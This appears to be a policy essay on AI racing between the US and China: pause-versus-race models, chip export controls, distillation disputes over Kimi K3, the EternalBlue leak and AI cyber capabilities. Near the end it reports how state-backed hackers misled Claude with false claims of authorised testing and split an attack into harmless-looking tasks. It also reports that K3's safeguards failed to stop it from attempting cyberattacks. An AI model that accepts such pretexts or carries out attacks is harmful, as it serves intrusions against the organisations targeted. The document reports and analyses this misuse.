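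| Cost of a disaster, where a safe win is worth 1 | The states are level | One state is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Both race | Both race |
| **2** | Each pauses only if the other does | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| **5** | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
| **10** | Both pause | Both pause |

A lead helps in some of these cases and hurts in others. At a cost of 5, a lead makes both states choose to pause without needing to trust each other, whereas without one the pause would rest on a fragile understanding. At a cost of 2, a lead rules out a mutual pause, because the leader is safe enough to stop and the laggard takes the opportunity to keep racing.

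These results depend on giving states only two options. If states could also make small cuts in safety, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would need a disaster cost of at least 4, up from about 1.6, because a tiny cut gives a slight advantage at very little risk. In the Armstrong model, when luck plays no part, going from full safety to 99 per cent turns an even chance of winning into a certain win. A treaty that forbids an obvious sprint may therefore still leave each side making small cuts to its precautions. A state that pauses in the model can still win the race, so a pause is closer to continuing with every precaution in place than to a ban.

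Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely to serve their interests. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which his successor revoked in January 2025. Opinion polls are better evidence of public worry than of what a president would do in a close race.

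The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose both think a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the probability of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 5. By the threshold in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the more worried government would prefer to hold back if its rival did. But the less worried one will race regardless, so the more worried government's best response is to race too.

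## The US chip export controls and China's response

In the Armstrong model, slowing the laggard lets the leader take more precautions. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China by restricting its access to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Many of China's responses have been public, so the episode is unusually good evidence of how a rival reacts.

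### What the 2022 rules restricted

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued two rules that made it hard for China to buy the best chips or make its own. Sellers needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or components for supercomputers. They also needed one to equip Chinese factories that could make advanced chips, such as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans needed permission to give such factories any help.

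The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave mainly military reasons for the controls. It said China was using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. It also cited human rights abuses, including China's surveillance of its own citizens.

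President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said that in advanced chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that recent export controls on Russia had shown such measures could harm adversaries and weaken their forces over time. Commerce officials repeated his phrase about the lead when they briefed the public on the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

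The change of aim affects how threatening the policy looks to Beijing. Under the old approach, the limits rose as technology advanced, and China could expect to remain a few years behind. If the aim is the largest possible lead, Washington will want to widen the gap however far behind China already is. Sullivan defended the policy by arguing that China was already determined to overtake the United States and would spend almost without limit to do it.

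### How the rules changed

The first rules used two tests for AI chips, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by making versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the link test with a limit on performance density, or processing power relative to the size of the chip. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that the revision also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop resale through intermediaries, and covered more chipmaking equipment.

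In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers and exempted certain allies. Nvidia said the rule would do nothing for American security (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it. Washington also began to allow limited sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line, so the controls have not always tightened.

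Until late 2026 the US export controls applied to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could legally rent time on one in Malaysia. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that under a rule of 16 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s, far fewer than leading companies use to train a new model.

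The rule also covers chips already in place. A foreign data centre that later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese customer needs authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

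### Chips and minerals

China was trying to make its own chips before the US imposed the controls. It set up a state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and added a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in May 2024.

The main Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Huawei's Ascend line. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is moving its software to Ascend chips. Huawei's forthcoming 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, so matching one Rubin on this measure would take about 18 of Huawei's chips. The difference in memory is smaller. The 950DT holds half as much as Rubin and moves data about a fifth as fast. China could make up some of the shortfall by using more chips, but the limits on chipmaking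 equipment make that harder.

China has also imposed export controls. In August 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington tightened the chip controls again, and suspended the ban in November 2025. China's dominance in minerals also gave it leverage in its 2025 tariff dispute with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Chinese restrictions on magnets have affected Tesla's humanoid robot, although the robot is unrelated to the military uses that Washington cited in 2022.

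### Smuggled and rented computing

The most prominent smuggling case involves Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer. In 2026 prosecutors charged him with helping to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. American officials have also come under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. Megaspeed denies diverting any of them to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

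Renting probably gave Chinese companies more reliable access. In January 2025, on the podcast ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer of several American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. These projections do not account for the effect of the new rule.

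### Efficient models and distillation

Chinese companies have also learned to do more with less computing power. DeepSeek's R1 model briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than the American model closest to it in price and ability.

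Many of these models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. This suits a company with few chips because customers can supply their own. But Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to charge little and release their models openly. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, who counts more than 1,100 language models in China and describes a price war.

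The most disputed shortcut is distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. Developers often do this with their own models or with permission. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it covertly with its Claude models. It said the three had used more than 24,000 fake accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. China's government calls such accusations groundless. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, but only it has full records of who used its models.

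### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Users of the testing site Arena preferred it to the best American models for building the visible parts of websites, and it cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Estimates that China was six to twelve months behind had reassured American officials, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated K3 as ending that reassurance.

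Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and had switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

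The public evidence for distillation is suggestive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3's training data probably included Claude's outputs, but Moonshot could have collected some of them from the open web. The timing weakens part of the accusation, because Fable had come out only in June, which left little time to make it the main source of K3's abilities. Older Claude models are a more plausible source, and Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million of the earlier exchanges to Moonshot.

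In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said that the government had not shown its evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Nvidia's chief executive also disputed the White House account, although his company had an interest in avoiding tighter controls. On present evidence, Moonshot probably benefited from American models and chips, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

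On 24 July, two days after Kratsios's accusation, the Department of Homeland Security signed an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything built on its models. The order became public only on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The department said that DeepSeek sent users' data to servers in China and that its products had security flaws. A government can have such concerns about a supplier without wanting to hold back the supplier's country. China's foreign ministry still accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

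### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap range from almost nothing to most of a year, mainly because they use different tests and units. Lea's report of October 2026 put it at 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, based on scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model on the LiveBench test. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

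Percentages like these can hide a large difference in ability, because a test that two models answer almost perfectly cannot measure how much better one of them is. CAISI's spring 2026 results show this problem.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
|---|---|---|
| **High-school mathematics contest (PUMaC)** | 96% | 96% |
| **Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond)** | 96% | 90% |
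| **Abstract puzzles, partly secret (ARC-AGI-2)** | 79% | 46% |
| **Rewriting software in another language, secret (PortBench)** | 78% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 scored about the same on the mathematics contest, but GPT-5.5 did much better on the tests that developers could not easily prepare for. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4's. CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of about two months. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants the US to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

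In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains a different problem with measuring the gap in months. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the American model it beats and four months behind the one that beats it, so the gap could be reported as either figure. CAISI avoids this choice by fitting a smooth line to each country's models.

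Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. A later Epoch estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware in November 2026, put China's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The gap in hacking ability was also large when K3 came out. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore a gap of six to eight months in general ability, despite the headlines about K3.

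It is less clear whether the gap is growing. CAISI thought so in May, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. In late November, the best American model scored 65 on a revised version of that index, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could reach nine months, but this is a projection.

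### The Chinese account

An opinion piece in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes a spiral much like the one in Jervis's theory. Its author, who directs an institute for cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that Washington treats any narrowing of its lead as a threat and responds with restrictions, which push China to strengthen its own technology and defences. Washington then sees this as a "new threat" and restricts China further.

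To test this, one has to separate what the controls caused from what China would have done anyway.

| Response | What came before October 2022 | What the controls probably added |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic chips** | A state fund from 2014 and a national plan from 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Urgency, and Chinese customers for Huawei who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia |
| **Mineral controls** | Chinese dominance of supply | A reason to use it, though the restrictions of 2025 were also a response to tariffs |
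| **Smuggling and renting** | Some ordinary use of foreign cloud services | Almost all the smuggling, and probably much of the renting |
| **Efficient and open-weight models** | Commercial reasons to cut costs and win users | A stronger reason to economise on computing |
| **Distillation** | A common technique that saves time and money | A stronger reason to copy, since copying needs less computing |

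The 2022 rules therefore did not prompt China's ambition to lead in AI, which they cited as one of their reasons. But American restrictions also began before 2022. During his first term President Trump blacklisted Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and Huawei built its own phone operating system after it lost access to Google's software. Those measures gave China an early warning that it could not rely on American suppliers, though they came too late to explain a fund it set up in 2014.

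The Chinese account also poorly describes how the controls were tightened. Washington accused Moonshot of relying on American chips and models, which is nearly the opposite of alarm at Chinese self-reliance. Washington was mostly reacting to evasion, and the 2023 and 2026 revisions closed routes around the earlier rules. The H200 licences show that each round did not have to be harsher than the last. The spiral fits the mineral controls better, because there each government answered the other's restrictions with its own.

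### The American account

The United States says the controls keep China, a military rival, from buying and using the restricted technology. The Straits Times reports some evidence of this demand: at least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips.

There is also good evidence that computing power is scarce in China. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of K3's release because it did not have enough. Chinese companies pay smugglers for chips and rent machines abroad, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily get good chips at home. They also rushed to reserve overseas capacity before the November rule.

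It is harder to establish whether chip scarcity has held back Chinese models. The controls were in force for the whole period that Epoch measured, so there is no earlier gap for comparison. The steady seven-month gap could mean that the controls made little difference, or that China would have caught up without them. American companies also have the advantage of more private investment, which in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025. That is more than twenty times the disclosed figure for China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state money.

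The November rule offers a better test because it suddenly closed one large source of computing. The Institute for Progress attributed a quarter of China's capacity to remote access. If the rule cut off all of that, and capacity were otherwise doubling every year, it would set China back about five months. The real loss should be smaller, since companies can still rent below the limit, apply for licences or find other suppliers. By late November there were reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, had delayed new models for lack of chips, and that data centres in Asia had unused capacity. These reports came within two weeks of the rule, too soon to show a lasting effect on what Chinese models can do.

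### Whose safety margin changed

The controls probably lengthened the United States' lead somewhat. In theory, whoever is ahead can be more careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied this reasoning in 2026 when he promised to slow his company's most advanced work and called for tighter chip controls. Other American companies made similar promises. President Trump rejected new guardrails and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Any extra time therefore went toward safety only where companies chose to use it that way, and no public evidence shows how much of their caution depended on the controls.

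With less computing power, a Chinese company could easily decide to train its next model before it finishes testing the current one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the assessment did not examine why, and Moonshot, K3's developer, might have built the same safeguards even with plenty of chips. To find out whether the export controls reduced safety work, researchers would need to know how Chinese companies divided their computing between training and safety before and after each rule.

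Some of the harm falls on countries outside the rivalry. The five countries named in the November rule have to apply for licences, and some data centres in the region have lost customers. If a shortage of chips makes Chinese companies more likely to publish their models' parameters, everyone also faces the risk of misuse, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Publishing them also gives poorer countries cheap and capable AI, so the effect on others is partly beneficial.

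Controls can also make it harder for Washington to judge how close its rival is, because smuggled chips do not appear in trade statistics. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities usually makes a race safer. Renting under licence is easier to monitor than smuggling because the data centre must record who its customers are, and its owner can also cut them off. Washington could have used this to raise safety on both sides, for example by offering Chinese companies more rented computing if they let outsiders test their models before release. It would have had to accept a smaller lead, and China might have refused.

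The United States first justified the controls on military grounds, but public evidence is weakest on whether they serve that purpose. Tests of commercial models reveal little about what China's armed forces can do. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but an army may need far fewer to analyse images or guide drones, and smugglers could supply that many. The controls could therefore badly hurt Chinese AI companies while doing little to protect the United States from China's army.

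## EternalBlue: a state's secret cyber weapon that spread worldwide

The harm that the chip controls do to other countries is hard to measure, partly because it is still growing. The harm from EternalBlue, an older case from before AI systems could find serious software flaws on their own, is much better documented. EternalBlue was a hacking tool that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, used to break into Windows computers. After strangers stole it and published it in 2017, other attackers used it to do billions of dollars of damage. Many of the victims were hospitals and companies that had no part in any rivalry between states.

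### How the tool got out

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation. Microsoft did not know about the flaw, so it could not fix it. The tool was very useful to the NSA. SANS (2017), a security training company, cites an employee who said that using it "was like fishing with dynamite".

The agency also knew the danger. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post story, cites former employees who remembered officials discussing whether they should tell Microsoft. They kept using the tool for more than five years instead. Another former official feared that a target would notice EternalBlue and turn it on the United States, in which case "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*

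In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were. Once the NSA learned that the group had EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Goodin notes in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Windows users could see that Microsoft considered the update critical, but they did not know that thieves already had a working tool to exploit the flaw.

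### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them, and it spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything. That evening a security researcher found a way to stop it from locking more devices.

The attack disrupted British hospitals badly, although they were not its specific target. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that it affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England. It locked staff out of their devices at 34 of these trusts. The other 46 were not infected but still lost services, often because they shut down systems as a precaution. Health officials estimated that trusts cancelled 19,494 appointments, and they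 identified at least 139 patients who lost urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The health service reported no harm to patients, but it did not count the diverted ambulances or the cancelled appointments with family doctors. In 2018 the health department put the cost at £92 million, most of it for computer support and repairs.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It began in Ukraine, where the attackers had tampered with an update to widely used accounting software, and spread abroad through the networks of international companies. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no reliable way to recover their files even if they paid. The Danish shipping company Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

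| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | At least 200,000 computers in 100 or more countries | Ukraine and, by Microsoft's count, 64 other countries |
| **Estimated cost worldwide** | Up to about $4 billion | About $10 billion |
| **Whom the US and British governments blamed** | North Korea (December 2017) | Russia's armed forces (February 2018) |

The number of machines and the costs are approximate. SC Magazine put WannaCry's total at more than 300,000 computers. The $4 billion figure comes from Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, and other estimates were much lower. The figure for NotPetya is a White House assessment. It overstates the damage from EternalBlue alone, because NotPetya also spread by other means, including stolen passwords.

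Russia and North Korea denied responsibility. The first official statements blaming them included little evidence, but American prosecutors later published detailed charges against a North Korean programmer and six Russian military intelligence officers.

### The case for keeping a flaw secret

A government that finds a software flaw can use it to spy or attack as long as nobody fixes it. But the flaw exists in every copy of the software, including the copies that run the government's own hospitals and power stations. Telling the manufacturer protects everyone who installs the patch, including rivals, and eventually ends the government's access.

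The danger of keeping a flaw secret depends partly on how likely others are to find it. For their RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016. All of them relied on "zero-day" flaws, which had no public patch when they were found.

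On average an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection. At that rate, a government with 50 secret flaws would lose about three a year this way. Over the whole 14 years, outsiders found and disclosed 40 per cent of the flaws, so the risk depends heavily on how long a government means to keep a flaw secret.

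Ablon and Bogart suggest two explanations for the low yearly rate at which others discover the same flaw, and both support keeping flaws secret. One is that software is full of flaws, so fixing one gives users little protection because an attacker can find another. The other is that flaws are very hard to find, so a rival probably does not have the same one. But they also note that even a small chance of discovery may be too high when the possible harm is severe.

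Ablon and Bogart compared privately held flaws with those that other people made public. A government deciding which flaws to keep secret would rather know how many of them a rival also holds in secret, and Ablon and Bogart say that this overlap could be higher or lower than the one they measured. AI systems that find flaws could also make past overlap rates a poor guide to future ones.

The study's larger problem for EternalBlue is that it did not measure theft. Independent researchers tend to find flaws one at a time, but a thief can take a whole collection at once, along with working tools. Using a tool can also expose it to others. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group widely linked to China had used versions of other NSA tools from March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an American attack.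 A low rate of rediscovery is therefore not enough to show that a secret is safe.

Suppose a government uses a software flaw to gather intelligence worth $100 million a year, and the tool that exploits the flaw has a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year. If a leak would cost the world $14 billion, roughly the combined estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, the expected loss is $280 million a year. Disclosing the flaw would be better for the world. But if only a fifth of the damage would fall on the government's own country, that country's expected loss is $56 million a year, which is less than the intelligence is worth, so the government keeps the flaw secret. The other $224 million, which falls on other countries, is the externality. Apart from the $14 billion, these figures are invented, since nobody outside the NSA can say what the intelligence from EternalBlue was worth.

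### How the United States decides

The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. The journalist Zetter describes how it is supposed to work in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that finds a flaw submits a description of it and recommends whether to disclose the flaw. Other agencies then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. These agencies include the NSA and the CIA, which want access to foreign networks, and the Department of Homeland Security, which has to protect American ones.

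If the agencies cannot agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the agency that found it has seven working days to do so. If they keep the flaw secret, they review the decision every year, or within one working day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are using the flaw. They can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

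The process existed on paper from 2010, but a former White House adviser told Zetter that agencies did not follow it properly until after 2013. The NSA internally reviewed the flaws it found. It must have started using EternalBlue by about 2012, so the NSA itself, which benefited most from the secret, probably made the original decision to keep it.

In November 2017, the U.S. government published a new charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about the stolen tools. The charter favours disclosing flaws unless the government has an overriding national interest in using them, but it leaves large exceptions. Agencies need not submit flaws that they bought under a confidentiality agreement or received from a foreign government under certain arrangements.

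Outsiders cannot easily check how well the process works. In *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier, a critic of official secrecy about flaws, cites the NSA director's claim that the government discloses 91 per cent of the flaws it discovers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year but not the number of flaws the government kept. Ten of the 39 had come up for review in earlier years, so the agencies had first decided to keep them. A high rate of disclosure is less reassuring if some disclosures come after years of use, as when the NSA eventually told Microsoft about EternalBlue's flaw.

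Even an honest review could badly misjudge the danger. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to estimate such risks, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines. The charter also puts American interests first, and foreign hospitals have no vote. The process can make the NSA consider harm to other Americans, but it does much less to make the agency consider harm to people abroad.

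### Patches and responsibility

In the NSA's defence, Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry. The National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation was running unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Officials had sent two alerts asking trusts to install it. They had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Two years later, when reports blamed EternalBlue for an attack on the city of Baltimore, Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) observed that updating Windows was still enough to block the tool. American officials disputed that EternalBlue had played any part in the Baltimore attack.

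Some users had less choice about updating, because about 5 per cent of the health service's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing regular updates in 2014. This included software inside MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. Hospitals could have disconnected these machines from the network, though this would have disrupted some of their work. Careful users suffered too, since hospitals that avoided infection lost access to records they shared with infected ones, and NotPetya could use stolen passwords to spread to patched machines.

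If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, XP would still have been receiving updates, and users would have had five years to install the patch, though some would have delayed anyway. Skilled attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw, and Ablon and Bogart found that turning a flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Early disclosure could therefore have caused smaller attacks in 2012. It would still probably have prevented much of the damage in 2017, because far fewer machines would have been vulnerable when the tool came out. Russia might have attacked Ukraine by another route, so the argument for early disclosure is stronger for WannaCry, which depended more on EternalBlue.

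Secrecy and poor maintenance both contributed to the harm, and reducing either would have helped. The NSA could also have given a much more prominent warning once it knew about the theft, since by then it had little secrecy left to protect.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

The harm came from the NSA losing control of the tool and did not depend on a rival responding to the agency's advantage. Hacking can also frighten rivals, as the scholar Ben Buchanan explains in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

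His argument begins with the fact that serious cyber operations take time. An attacker has to get into a network, learn how it works and prepare something that will damage it. A government that wants the option of attacking in a crisis therefore has to break in long before the crisis starts. But governments also break in to defend themselves. They can get into foreign hackers' computers to learn which targets the hackers have chosen and what tools they use. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe the NSA doing this to hackers linked to China's army.

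Suppose the rival finds the intruder. Access that lets someone read files can often let them delete files too, so the rival cannot tell whether it has found defensive scouting or the first stage of an attack. If it assumes the worst, it will strengthen its own hacking forces and break into more foreign networks, and the other side will have the same difficulty when it finds those intrusions.

EternalBlue is an unusually clear example of the problem Jervis described, in which observers cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones. As far as anyone has shown, the NSA used it to gather intelligence. The attackers behind WannaCry used it for extortion, and those behind NotPetya used it for destruction. A government that found EternalBlue in its network in 2015 could not have told from the tool alone which of these the intruder intended.

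The record since then is less alarming than the theory. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict, most of it minor, in only 20. They concluded that states were showing restraint. Even NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyber attack in history, led to sanctions and criminal charges rather than military force. Governments may have learned that most intruders are spies, and they tolerate spying because they all do it. An intrusion can even calm fears if the spy finds that the rival is not planning an attack.

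This is good evidence against the idea that hacking readily leads to war. It bears less on Buchanan's claim that intrusions create fear and provoke more intrusions, since that can go on for years without any shooting. The calm may also depend on circumstances. The United States and Britain took about seven months to publicly blame anyone for each of the 2017 attacks, and they could wait because neither attack threatened their ability to defend themselves. A government that found an intruder in its air-defence network during a military crisis might have only hours to judge what the intruder intended.

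## AI models that can attack computer networks

The EternalBlue exploit came from a government spy agency, but in April 2026 a private company, Anthropic, announced an AI model that could find serious software flaws and write code to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic restricted the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about fifty organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Whether the model helps or harms other countries depends mostly on whether the repairs arrive before similar models spread.

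### The espionage campaign of 2025

State-backed hackers were already using weaker models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had detected the operation that September. The hackers told Claude that it was carrying out authorised security tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

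Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only a handful of decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to test its account, and China routinely denies sponsoring hackers.

If the account is right, progress at Anthropic, an American company, gave a rival country's spies a better tool within months. But the hackers were using Anthropic's service, so the company could notice them and close their accounts. It could not have done that if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

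### What the tests measured

The most careful public measurements of Mythos come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Its main test simulates an attack on a company network of about twenty computers. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

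Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

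AI models perform better at cyber attacks when their operators spend more on computing power for each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released before Mythos, reports that performance rose steadily as computing power multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. A wealthy government can therefore get better results than a small gang from the same model.

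AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean a nearly sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so those tasks cannot measure further improvement.

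In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cyber capability for the first time, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". The model was GPT-6 Astra, and the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved "Critical", the top level, for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI limited the full capability to a small group of testers, and the version it sold to the public refuses advanced hacking requests.

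### Defended networks

AISI's simulated networks contained deliberate weaknesses and had no human defenders or software to detect intruders. Mythos Preview also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

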